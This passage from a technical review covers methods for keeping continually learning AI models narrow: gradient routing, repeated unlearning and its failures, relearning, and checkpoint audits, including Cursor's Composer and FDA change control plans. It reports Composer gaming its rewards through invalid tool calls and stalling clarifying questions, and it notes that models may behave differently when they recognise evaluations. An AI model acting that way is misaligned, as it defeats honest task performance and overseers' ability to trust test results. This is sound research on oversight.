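where Eᵢ is a module and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The main module is always on. No learned router is involved, since the labels decide which modules run in training and the developer decides afterwards.

GRAM is less strict than Selective Gradient Masking. When the model trains on virology, the virology module always changes, and the shared parameters also change with a probability called auxiliary spread. When it trains on general text, the shared parameters always change, and a randomly chosen module also runs and changes with a second probability, called core robustness. Including random modules in general training keeps general ability steady whichever modules are on.

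Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same loss. A score of 1 means the model is as good as one trained normally on all the data. In their first experiment, they trained models of 26 million parameters on children's stories covering 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. GRAM scored 0.95 on topics whose modules were on, and separately trained filtered models scored 0.96. On removed topics, GRAM scored 0.77 and the filtered models 0.78. A model can score this high on a removed topic because training on other children's stories lets it predict much of a story about, for example, aliens. After brief fine-tuning on the removed topics, GRAM rose to 0.86 and the filtered models to 0.87. An unlearning method called MaxEnt rose from 0.84 to 0.98, which undid nearly all of its effect.

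The same experiment shows the downside of auxiliary spread. The score on removed topics was 0.69 when unwanted topics never changed the shared parameters and 0.89 when they always did, rising to 0.97 after fine-tuning. But preventing these changes also lowered general performance from 0.97 to 0.90, because the shared parameters no longer learned anything useful from stories on those topics.

The researchers next trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM roughly matched five separately filtered models with a fifth of the training compute. LoRA adapters trained on top of a frozen, filtered model did about as well, so a developer with accurate labels may not need gradient routing.

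The methods' results diverged when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels from models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and adapters both treated the unlabelled text as permitted, and scored 0.85 on the removed subjects. GRAM ran and updated every module on that text, and scored 0.60. Its general performance was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering. This is the most useful result for a developer with an unreliable filter, although the researchers first had to shrink each module from 10% of the main module's size to 1.25%. They also removed labels without regard to difficulty, so the doubt about random errors applies here too.

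As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and both methods left the model further behind on removed subjects. Resistance to fine-tuning also improved, but the test became easier to pass because it always used about half a million tokens per subject while the training sets grew a hundredfold. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM also did unexpectedly well on the subject it was meant to keep, which they attributed to a change in how they combined gradients from different batches.

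### Adding removable experts to a finished model

These methods all start from an untrained model, but most specialised products start from one that is already trained. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move knowledge that a model already has. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5, one of the three models they used, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token.

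REX finds the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text uses most relative to general text, copies them, and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text can change only the copies and the router, while general text runs without the copies. Extra penalties train the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies and other tokens elsewhere. The developer then deletes the copies and lightly applies RMU to clean up what remains.

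The clean-up was essential. Qwen3.5 originally scored 83.2% on a biology test where guessing scores 25%. Deleting the copied experts reduced this only to 62.9%, and RMU then reduced it to 32.4%. When the researchers put the copies back into the cleaned model, it scored 80.8%. So the copies held the knowledge, but much of it had also stayed in the permanent parameters, where RMU may only have suppressed it.

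Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which they had removed the life-science material. This experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing a removable module in an update cycle. The table gives scores on the biology test.

| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts deleted and remainder cleaned, before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
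| Fine-tuned with the experts in place, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Fine-tuned after deleting the experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuned after the same RMU clean-up alone | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Keeping the experts in place during fine-tuning clearly reduced how much biology knowledge the models regained, apparently because the experts absorbed some of the learning that would otherwise have revived it elsewhere in the model. Even so, one round of fine-tuning on harmless data raised biology scores by 8 to 25 points. On a cybersecurity test, the same procedure raised scores by less than 5 points, and Qwen3.5's score did not rise at all. Because the original models knew the biology, these results are only weak evidence about a system whose developer filtered that knowledge out of its pretraining data.

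### Could an update stream use a removable module?

Nobody has tested gradient routing over repeated update cycles, so what follows is an extrapolation. Roland and colleagues distinguish their setting from continual learning because they had all the data at the start.

A developer could adapt the rules of Selective Gradient Masking fairly directly. In each cycle, the filter would put clearly off-domain items in the forget set and clearly permitted ones in the retain set, and leave doubtful ones unlabelled. The developer would train on all three groups, then switch the module off, test the system and release it. Leaving doubtful items unlabelled would let the system still learn from the many permitted documents that a keyword list flags by mistake. Applying masks to an existing model of realistic size also seems feasible. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning methods, used them to write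 invented people's details into chosen weights while continuing the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model. It reports that this takes a lot of memory, because training must calculate every gradient before discarding any.

Emptying the module after every cycle would stop off-domain knowledge from building up inside it, but may also prevent absorption, which depends on the module already having useful features when a missed item arrives. An empty module has none, so at the start of each cycle, missed items would change the shared parameters much as they do in ordinary training.

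The developer could instead keep the module, switching it on for training and off for users. Jin and colleagues' results support this, since their models recovered less biology when the experts stayed in place. But the company would then hold a growing store of the knowledge it wants to keep out of its product, which a theft or configuration mistake could expose. A compromise would be to train the module once on selected off-domain text, save it, and restore that copy at the start of every cycle. The module would then be useful from the first item of each cycle without accumulating knowledge from one cycle to the next.

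Several things could still go wrong, and no experiment has tested any of them over many cycles.

Switching off the module does not remove knowledge that has already leaked into the shared parameters. At a leakage of 0.02, fifty cycles would leak as much as one cycle with an ordinary filter. That is a great improvement, but the total still grows. It is also unclear whether leakage per cycle would stay constant, since it might fall as the module improves or rise once the shared parameters hold enough knowledge of the subject to compete with the module.

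**Shared parameters that drift.** A saved module fits the shared parameters it was trained with. After months of coding updates, its features might no longer help the rest of the model predict virology, and absorption would weaken without visible signs. The developer could retrain the module from time to time, but would have to handle the unwanted material again. Gradient routing also doesn't prevent skills learned through permitted work from transferring to other subjects.

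**Subjects without a module.** A narrow coding assistant has to exclude nearly everything except code, while most of these experiments removed one to four subjects. Roland and colleagues went up to 20 story topics, and removal weakened slightly as the number grew, perhaps because each topic had less data. A single module for everything off-domain might work better, but nobody has tried one on a mixture that broad. If users start discussing a subject that is new to the filter, the module gets no labelled examples of it. Absorption might still draw material about a new virus into a module already trained on virology, but it would be less likely to do so for an entirely new field.

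Removing a topic can also remove useful knowledge of related topics, as the 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment in the Wikipedia experiment shows. When Jin and colleagues removed biology, questions on biology and health accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in their general-knowledge score, though they make up only 15% of the test. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing could remove narrower areas of knowledge than filtering can, such as knowledge specific to weapons, but they accept that some loss may be unavoidable. The problem is worse for a coding assistant, because programmers need much of what Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module learned from papers on operating systems, networking, security and cryptography. The developer can either label this material off-domain, which makes the assistant worse at its job, or permit it, in which case the shared parameters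 learn it permanently.

**Learning from rewards.** Products such as Cursor's learn by reinforcement learning, but the only evidence here for routing with reinforcement learning comes from a toy experiment. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to walk around a grid of 25 squares and finish at either a diamond or a ghost. They labelled only some of the attempts, and each labelled attempt changed only the part of the network responsible for the destination reached. With labels on 5% of squares, the diamond part did about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels. A coding assistant's attempts are much harder to label. In one attempt, it may read a permitted file, look up how an exploit works and fix a bug, then receive a single reward for all three. The developer would have to decide which of those steps may change the shared parameters.

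## Unlearning on a schedule

Premise 5 relies on removing off-domain knowledge that has got past the filter and into the model. Unlearning attempts this by training the model a little further to make it worse at chosen material. The developer supplies a forget set, which represents the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which represents the knowledge to keep. Most research concerns a single round of removal, often to satisfy a privacy request. A continually learning system would need a new round after every update cycle, or every few cycles, for as long as it stays in service.

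### Three unlearning objectives

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set. With a retain term added, the model minimises

L(θ) = −L_F(θ) + λ · L_R(θ)

where L_F and L_R are the average next-token losses on the forget set and the retain set, and λ sets how much the retain set counts. The minus sign means that training makes the forget set harder to predict. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, describe a common variant in which the second term instead penalises the model for predicting retained text differently than it did before unlearning.

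The first term in gradient ascent has no lower bound, as Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*. The loss on a virology article can rise without limit, so training keeps changing the model long after it has stopped predicting the article, and the extra changes damage its other abilities.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. Its forget term is

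L_NPO = −(2/β) · E[log σ(−β · log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)))]

where π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives to the unwanted answer y to a prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability the model gave it before unlearning, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly the push fades. If r is the ratio of the two probabilities, the strength of the push on one example is 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β = 1, it starts at 1, drops to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. Gradient ascent would still be pushing at full strength. Developers usually add a retain term to NPO as well.

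RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the model's internal activations and leaves its output alone:

L = ‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

Here h(x) stands for the activations at a chosen layer when the model reads text x, h₀(x) for the original model's activations, u for a fixed random direction, and c and α for constants. The first term makes activations on text from the forget set useless to later layers. The second keeps activations on retained text close to the original model's.

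Ren and colleagues classify RMU as a method that aims only to suppress knowledge, and gradient ascent and NPO as methods that aim to remove it. They add that a growing body of research finds that methods meant to remove knowledge often only suppress it.

### What a schedule adds

In each round, the developer has to find and remove any unwanted knowledge the system has gained since the last one, while leaving earlier removals intact. Finding this knowledge is hard because the filter missed the items it came from, but the forget set does not have to contain those items. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) treats the forget set as a curated collection that demonstrates the unwanted ability, whether or not the model trained on it. The developer still has to think of testing for an ability, but if tests show that a coding assistant has improved at virology,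 they can use virology papers as the forget set without tracing the conversations responsible.

Nearly all the experiments on repeated unlearning simulate a queue of deletion requests, with no new learning between them. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, distinguish this from a mixed setting, where a model alternates between learning and unlearning. They note that the new training data helps preserve the model's usefulness. A continually learning product is in the mixed setting, so the experiments may overstate how much repeated unlearning would damage it. They may also understate how much removed knowledge would return, since ordinary training can bring it back.

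Researchers also usually assume that earlier forget sets are unavailable, because a person who asks a company to delete their data does not expect it to keep a copy. A developer whose only goal is a narrow system could keep every forget set and use them all in each round. That would help protect earlier removals, but the rounds would get longer and the developer would have to store the material.

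### Damage that accumulates

Suppose each round of unlearning removes 3% of the system's remaining usefulness, a loss testers could easily miss. After 20 rounds the system has 0.97²⁰, or 54%, of its original usefulness, and after 100 rounds it has 5%. A developer who unlearned once a week would reach the twentieth round in under five months. For the system to keep 95% after 100 rounds, each round could remove only about 0.05%.

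A 3% loss is realistic for current methods. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) used TOFU, a standard test made of questions about 200 invented authors. A 1-billion-parameter model that had learned about these authors was made to forget ten of them, two at a time. Over the five rounds, NPO with a retain term lowered the model's overall utility score from 0.599 to 0.496, about 3.7% per round. Gradient ascent lowered it to 0.159, about 23% per round.

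Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) test much longer sequences of requests in *FIT to Forget*. Using gradient ascent to remove a whole forget set from Llama-3-8B at once did little harm, but when the requests arrived one by one, accuracy on both forgotten and retained material had dropped sharply after only 25. They then ran several methods through 300 requests to remove invented personal details, copyrighted text and harmful text such as rumours. The table shows the results after all 300. In the column for retained material, a score of 1 means that the model handles that material just as a model that never saw the forget set would.

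| Method | Retained material | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | 1.00 | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 24.4% | 0.0% |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.48 | 62.2% | 47.1% |
| NPO | 0.09 | 58.4% | 50.8% |
| NPO with retain term | 0.60 | 61.2% | 53.0% |
| FIT, their own method | 0.71 | 65.6% | 57.0% |

Gradient ascent alone destroyed the model, leaving its MMLU score near the 25% expected from guessing. NPO without a retain term lowered general knowledge by only 8 points, but the model lost nearly all the material it was meant to keep, which resembled the forget set. A specialised system could similarly lose the ability to do permitted work near the boundary of its domain, such as hospital software, while its headline benchmark scores still looked acceptable.

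The damage did not always increase with the number of requests. When gradient ascent included a retain term, the model scored 0.01 on retained material after 60 requests but 0.48 after 300, presumably because the retain term kept retraining it on that material. Under plain gradient ascent, Qwen3-14B lost retained material more slowly than Llama-3-8B, scoring 0.68 after 60 requests and reaching zero by 180.

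Assuming a constant percentage loss may be optimistic, because rounds can interfere with each other. Wuerkaixi and colleagues call this cascading degradation. They had a model forget five groups of TOFU authors in turn, using NPO with a retain term, and found that it had partly forgotten each later group before that group's turn. The method then unlearned this half-forgotten material as aggressively as if it were intact, which was more than it needed. At the same level of forgetting, removing a group in sequence reduced utility more than removing it from a fresh copy of the original model, and the gap widened with each round. The problem is worse when the forget sets are similar, as they would be for a coding assistant that picks up a little more virology every month.

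Their remedy, ALKN, trains a copy of the model to know the unwanted material better, then subtracts the resulting parameter change from the original model. It also concentrates each round on different parameters and eases off on material that the model has partly forgotten. Wuerkaixi and colleagues report that it keeps over 95% of the model's utility. Xu and colleagues found that it still worked moderately well after 300 requests, with 62.2% on MMLU. But when Belieni and colleagues tried it on their 1-billion-parameter model, utility fell to 0.004 after five requests. Because these results differ so much, a developer would have to test ALKN on their own model rather than rely on published figures.

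In *ICU-Bench*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter image-and-text models on 1,000 invented medical reports and employment contracts, then made 100 successive requests to forget seven people each. Under gradient ascent, one of the models, LLaVA-1.5, scored 69.7% on an outside test of questions about images after the first request, 23.0% after ten and 0.7% after twenty. NPO gave no valid results on either model by the tenth request.

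MMUnlearner, the strongest method on several of their measures, failed in a way that a developer could easily overlook. After 100 requests, LLaVA still answered 57.3% of image questions about the retained people, compared with 67.2% for the original model, but its score on the outside test fell from 69.3% to 12.1%. The retain set protected little beyond its own contents. The method did much better on the other model, Qwen2-VL, where the outside score fell from 76.8% to 68.0%. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) reports 48.0% instead of 68.0%, although the two papers agree on the scores after 20 and 50 requests.

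### Removed knowledge that comes back

Later rounds of unlearning can undo earlier ones. In *CATA*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed five kinds of object, one after another, from CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions. For each object, they calculated a parameter change to make the model forget it, then applied the average of all the changes so far. Accuracy on the first object fell from 64% to 0 and stayed there through the next two removals, then rose to 4% after the fourth and 16% after the fifth. They attribute this recovery to conflicts between the changes, where one removal increased a parameter that another had decreased. Averaging also shrinks each change as more are added, which may explain some of the recovery.

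Wang and colleagues saw the same thing on a longer sequence of requests. After every ten, they measured how far accuracy on all previously forgotten people had risen since the last check, counting any fall as zero. For MMUnlearner, the average rise per check was 1.95 points over the first 50 requests and 5.45 points over all 100.

Shi and colleagues argue that weaker forgetting and the return of old knowledge have one cause. In a simple linear model, each round of unlearning changes the parameters by

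θₜ = (I + M_F − λM_R) θₜ₋₁ − c

where M_F and M_R describe how strongly the forget set and retain set depend on each direction in parameter space, and c is a constant vector for that round. If successive forget sets share a direction in which the forget set outweighs the retain set by at least ρ, each round multiplies the parameters' component in that direction by at least 1 + ρ. With ρ = 0.1, twenty rounds multiply it by 6.7. Something has to stop this growth before the model breaks. Later updates can do less in that direction, which leaves new material poorly forgotten, or they can cancel earlier updates, which brings old material back. Shi and colleagues report both effects in image classifiers. Their theorems prove the growth only for linear models, so it is still a conjecture that this mechanism explains what happens in language models.

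Ordinary training on harmless data can also revive removed knowledge, and this is the bigger problem for a system that keeps learning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested which harmless data does this. They made a version of Llama-2-7B forget ten TOFU authors, then fine-tuned it on one of two datasets. The first had questions about the same authors, such as where one of them was born, but none that asked for their names. The second had questions that asked for the full names of different authors, phrased the same way as the forgotten questions.

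Questions with the same wording were much more effective at bringing back the forgotten names than questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-author questions restored nothing, while the same-wording questions restored names after a few updates. A method called SCRUB had suppressed the names soonest, but the same-wording questions restored them completely.

Yoon and colleagues traced this to unlearning's stronger effect on stock phrases than on keywords. For example, unlearning made the phrase "The full name of the author is" much less likely but suppressed the name after it less. Once harmless examples had restored the phrase, the name returned too. This challenges an earlier finding that data on a related topic revives the most knowledge. When Yoon and colleagues repeated that work with equal amounts of training, most of the advantage disappeared. In a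 test on Harry Potter, even the filler text "Lorem ipsum" revived about as much knowledge as text about the books.

A filter that screens by subject would not stop this kind of data. A coding assistant's update stream often repeats forms such as questions with short answers and step-by-step explanations, and a forget set of exam questions could share them. Restricting updates to an adapter may not help either, because Yoon and colleagues found that fine-tuning with LoRA brought back forgotten names faster than fine-tuning all the parameters.

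Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, looked for the mechanism in two-layer networks small enough for researchers to read what the weights encode. They trained each network to recognise several logical rules, then erased one. After gradient ascent, the weights for the erased rule still pointed in almost the same direction as before, so only a slight adjustment was hiding it. They next trained the network on the other rules alone for up to 60 passes through the data. The erased rule returned in 46% of runs after gradient ascent, and in 83% after erasure by subtracting a parameter change. As it returned, the weights retraced almost exactly the path along which the erasure had moved them. Kodama and colleagues suggest that rules share features, so training on the other rules repairs the features that the erased one needs.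 These networks are tiny, but O'Brien and colleagues and Jin and colleagues saw the same kind of recovery in large models.

Tests of a model's output cannot rule this out, as Lee and colleagues showed. They trained one model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions on both languages matched those of the English-only model almost perfectly. Yet when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

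A developer who measures coding ability will notice if repeated unlearning gradually damages it. Unlearned knowledge that returns is harder to manage, because each later update trains the model on mostly harmless data and can revive what the last round of unlearning hid, even if every release passes its tests.

Suppression might be enough for some products. If only the developer can train the model, and unlearning is always the last step before release, users never get a version in which the knowledge has returned. Ren and colleagues accept that suppressing output may suffice for filtering harmful knowledge, whereas legal deletion may require removal. But a model that only suppresses knowledge isn't narrow as defined here, because a modest effort would still draw the knowledge out. The product would also depend on every future round of unlearning working as well as the last.

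### How far the repairs have got

Belieni and colleagues try to protect earlier removals with orthogonal projection. A layer with weights W turns an input x into Wx. If an update ΔW satisfies ΔW·x = 0 for an input from an earlier forget set, the layer responds to that input exactly as before. After each round, the method saves the main directions of the forget set's inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix V. In later rounds, it replaces the gradient G with

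G(I − VVᵀ)

which removes any change along those directions. It does not need to store the old forget sets. In the five-round test on the 1-billion-parameter model, utility under gradient ascent ended at 0.461 with projection and 0.159 without. NPO improved from 0.496 to 0.532, which lowers the loss from about 3.7% to 2.3% per round. If those rates held for 20 rounds, the model would keep 62% of its utility instead of 47%.

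Belieni and colleagues used models of up to 3 billion parameters, ran each test once, and did not check whether later training restored the removed knowledge. They also allowed each request to reserve up to 256 directions per layer, so a layer with 2,048 inputs could have none left after eight requests. The projection applies only to unlearning updates, but a continually learning system also makes learning updates. A developer could project those too, which might keep removed knowledge from returning, but the system could then no longer learn its own subject in any reserved direction.

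To keep removed objects from returning, *CATA* compares the changes from all rounds, parameter by parameter, and discards those that go against the majority. No removed objects returned in the smaller of two CLIP models, but in the larger one, the fourth object rose from 0 to 8% after the fifth removal. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* reports that merging also limits damage, with an outside score of 76.8% after 100 *ICU-Bench* requests. However, *CATA* applies the combined change to the original model each time. A system that learns between rounds has no fixed original, so its developer would have to recalculate the old changes or hope that they still fit.

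A simpler repair is to vary the wording of the forget set. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the questions in many ways before unlearning, so that the model could not lower its score just by suppressing one stock phrase. After 50 steps of unlearning, the similarly worded questions no longer brought back any names. The model also forgot faster and so suffered less damage, and its average score on retained authors rose from 0.16 to 0.31. Rephrasing adds little enough work to be used in every round. However, the main evidence comes from one round of forgetting invented names, and a subject such as virology has no single keyword to suppress.

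FIT skips requests that repeat earlier ones, chooses a gentler or harsher method for each request, and changes only the quarter of the layers most involved. Without the choice of method, the model's GSM8K score after 300 requests fell from 57.0% to 14.1%. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the finished models on retained and unrelated data. When they mixed the two, less forgotten material returned with FIT than with the other methods. FIT is the only one of these repairs with published tests of both a long sequence of requests and harmless retraining, but the retraining happened only once, after the last request.

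Lee and colleagues' repair moves the permitted knowledge into new parameters and leaves the suppressed knowledge behind. The developer unlearns a subject in the usual way, then trains a fresh, randomly initialised model to imitate the result. In the tests with Korean, and in others where the forgotten skill was multiplication and division, some of these students relearned nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen the subject. Students of RMU-treated models did less well in arithmetic, where RMU had forgotten less and damaged more to begin with. To save computation, the student can also start from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

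θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old model to replace. At its strongest setting, this matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

This is the best evidence that unlearning can remove knowledge, and Kodama and colleagues' experiments on small networks support it. When they erased a rule by training a new network to imitate the old one on permitted data only, later training on the other rules never brought the erased rule back. Starting the student from a damaged copy of its teacher risks subliminal learning, because the two are closely related and the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities. However, Lee and colleagues' relearning tests suggest that little knowledge gets through this way.

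Distilling the model takes more than half the compute of a pretraining run, so a company that updates its model every few hours cannot do it for each clean-up. It could distil once or twice a year, perhaps when it was already planning to train a smaller, cheaper version, and rely on weaker methods in between.

Researchers judge the other methods against retraining from scratch without the unwanted data. Retraining avoids accumulating damage and leftover knowledge, but it takes even more compute than distillation. Restoring an earlier copy of the model could save much of that compute. Retraining also depends on finding the unwanted data, some of which the original filter has already missed. It would help only if the filter had improved since then or if tests had revealed which subject to look for.

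| Repair | Main language or image model tested | Rounds of unlearning | Test of later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | Llama-3.2, 1 and 3 billion parameters | 5 | None |
| Majority vote on changes (*CATA*) | CLIP | 5 in the main test | Later removals only |
| Rephrased forget set | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 1 | Harmless data |
| FIT | Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B | 300 | Harmless data, once at the end |
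| Distillation into a new model | 100 million parameters | 1 | The forgotten subject itself |

None of these tests alternated unlearning with cycles of new learning. The obvious experiment is to train a model in cycles on in-domain data with a small amount of off-domain data mixed in, unlearn the off-domain material after each cycle, and run an elicitation test after the next one.

### Unlearning needs a named target

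All three objectives need a forget set, so the developer has to specify what the model should forget. This suits a privacy request about one person or a safety policy covering a few dangerous subjects. For a narrow coding assistant, the range of subjects to exclude is open-ended, so unlearning has the same weakness as a block-list: the developer can't list them all. Each extra subject also adds to the damage.

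A forget set containing everything except code would overlap with the retain set almost everywhere, because a coding assistant has to understand requests that programmers write in ordinary language about hospitals, banks and games. One term of the objective would then undo the effect of the other. The results from *ICU-Bench* also suggest that any permitted ability missing from the retain set would be at risk.

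Distillation could avoid the need for a list. In Kodama and colleagues' version, the new network imitated the old one only on permitted data, so the choice of data worked as an allow-list. A developer could similarly train a fresh language model only on the old system's coding work. The new model could then learn about subjects absent from that work only indirectly, through the permitted data. But it would also need enough ordinary language to follow instructions, and after release it would resume learning from the same data stream, which lets unwanted material through.

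## Checkpoint audits and rollback

Premise 5 also allows for rollback, in which the developer replaces the current model with a copy saved before it learned the unwanted knowledge. Unlearning often leaves suppressed knowledge behind, but a restored copy has exactly its old parameters, so it contains nothing the model learned after the save. The developer also loses anything useful the model learned in that time, and any off-domain knowledge already in the saved copy remains. Rollback can therefore keep a system narrow only if tests find new off-domain knowledge soon after it appears.

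### Saving, testing and restoring

At the end of each update cycle, the developer saves a checkpoint and tests it against limits set beforehand. If every result is within its limit, it becomes an audited checkpoint, which the developer can release. Otherwise, the developer rejects it and goes back to the last audited checkpoint.

A fault found after release is harder to deal with, because the faulty version passed its audit and later versions may have passed with the same fault. The developer has to write a new test that detects the fault, then run it on older checkpoints to find one without the fault. With 80 checkpoints, testing the middle one and repeatedly halving the range takes about seven tests. Halving works only if the fault began at one checkpoint and is present in every later one.

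Storing only the changes between checkpoints can make it practical to keep them all. A full copy of a model with 1.04 trillion parameters takes about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving a full copy of each release, with a release every five hours, would fill 3.6 petabytes a year. But when Cursor trained Composer 2, the difference between the weights before and after a training step compressed to a few gigabytes. If the compressed difference between releases were 5 gigabytes, a year's 1,752 releases would need about 9 terabytes plus one full copy. A release that combines many training steps could need more.

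The developer also has to restore the state of the training process. Cursor uses Adam, an algorithm that keeps running averages of recent gradients. If the developer restored the weights but not these averages, the first few steps of new training would push the model in the direction of the updates just undone.

### Cursor's update loop

Cursor already saves, tests and releases new versions of its Composer model at this pace. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and has since renamed the product Grok Build (AlternativeTo, *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build*, 2026), but the model is still called Composer.

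Jackson and colleagues report that each of Cursor's training cycles begins with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor turns the users' responses into rewards, calculates how to adjust all the weights, and runs the new version through its test suites to check for significant regressions. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint. The process takes about five hours. This speed helps because the model then trains on data that it, or a nearly identical version, produced.

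In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, this training improved Composer 1.5. Users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and it responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many cycles these gains took.

Cursor tests for lost coding ability. Its main test, CursorBench, uses tasks from the engineering team's own work. Cursor also runs public coding benchmarks and checks behavior such as following instructions, code quality and handling interruptions. A version of Composer that had learned virology would pass all of these tests as long as it still coded well. This isn't a failure by Cursor, because it has never promised to keep Composer narrow.

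Learning from use also led Composer to exploit flaws in its rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues caught this through monitoring and changed the reward. Restoring an older checkpoint would have removed either habit only temporarily, because the same rewards would have taught it again.

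### Permitted changes fixed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has stricter rules for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, the US Code has allowed an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. The agency reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new authorisation.

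The December 2024 version of the guidance covers devices that update automatically, and suggests limiting how far those updates may go. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record the failure and not make the change. The FDA also prompts manufacturers to consider when they would roll back an update. These are recommendations, but departing from an authorised plan would generally put the device in breach of the law.

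One of the guidance's hypothetical examples resembles the problem of keeping a system's knowledge narrow. A manufacturer retrains software that detects when a hospital patient becomes unstable. The new version performs as well as the old one, but the manufacturer notices that it can now also predict instability before it begins. The plan didn't cover prediction, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before adding that use. In another example, a manufacturer has software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays and retrains it to find collapsed lungs as well, which also requires a new submission.

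The law also prevents a series of small changes from shifting the standard that new devices are compared against. A manufacturer can get some new devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. If that older device has changed under a plan, the U.S. Code allows a comparison only with the version from before those changes, unless the changed version has since been cleared in its own submission.

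A change control plan works like an allow-list for updates, which is what a narrow system needs. But in the patient-monitoring example, the manufacturer happened to notice the new ability, and tests of the planned improvement might have missed it. The FDA also recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. That is realistic for software that raises an alarm or flags an X-ray, but much harder for a language model that will try to answer almost any question.

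### What an audit for narrowness needs

An audit for narrowness has to include elicitation tests, which try to bring out hidden ability before measuring it. The developer could fine-tune a disposable copy of each checkpoint on a little ordinary in-domain data, then test it on excluded subjects. This would detect suppressed knowledge that the next few updates might revive. The developer could also train a second copy on a small amount of off-domain text and record how quickly it learns. If the copy reaches a given score in half the steps the original model needed, the checkpoint had probably already learned some of the subject, even if both models scored the same before fine-tuning.

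As the FDA recommends for medical devices, the developer should compare each checkpoint with both the original and the previous version. Comparing it with the previous version helps to locate a sudden change, and comparing it with the original shows the total change. The developer has to keep the original model itself, because old scores may not be comparable with new ones. For example, Cursor updates its benchmark, CursorBench, as its users' work changes. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, Composer 2 scored 61.3% on one version but 52.2% on a later version with harder tasks.

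The developer also has to keep tests out of the data used to update the model. If testers question the live product and their sessions enter the next training batch, the model may learn the very subjects they ask about. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a system could also learn to recognise the formal style of an evaluation and behave more cautiously during one. Testing an isolated copy with logging turned off would prevent the model from learning either from the test sessions. Reusing the same questions can also bias the results, because developers learn which changes improve the scores. The FDA wants test data kept from the model's developers, and asks manufacturers who reuse it how they will prevent this bias.

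Frequent retesting can also let a bad version through by luck. Suppose a version with too much off-domain knowledge has a 10% chance of passing, and the developer tries again with a similar version every five hours. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 41% after five attempts and 97% after 34 attempts, which take about a week. In practice the results would be correlated, since the versions and questions are similar, but the developer should still find the cause of a failure before testing again. The FDA's guidance permits another test when the manufacturer shows that the failure was unrelated to the planned changes.

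A full audit may not fit into a five-hour cycle. O'Brien and colleagues' heaviest fine-tuning test took 17 hours on a model less than a hundredth the size of Composer 2. A developer could spread the work over more processors, or run quick checks before every release and a full audit once a week. Loss on off-domain text would make a good quick check, and if it kept falling, the developer could run the next full audit early.

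### How much learning a rollback loses

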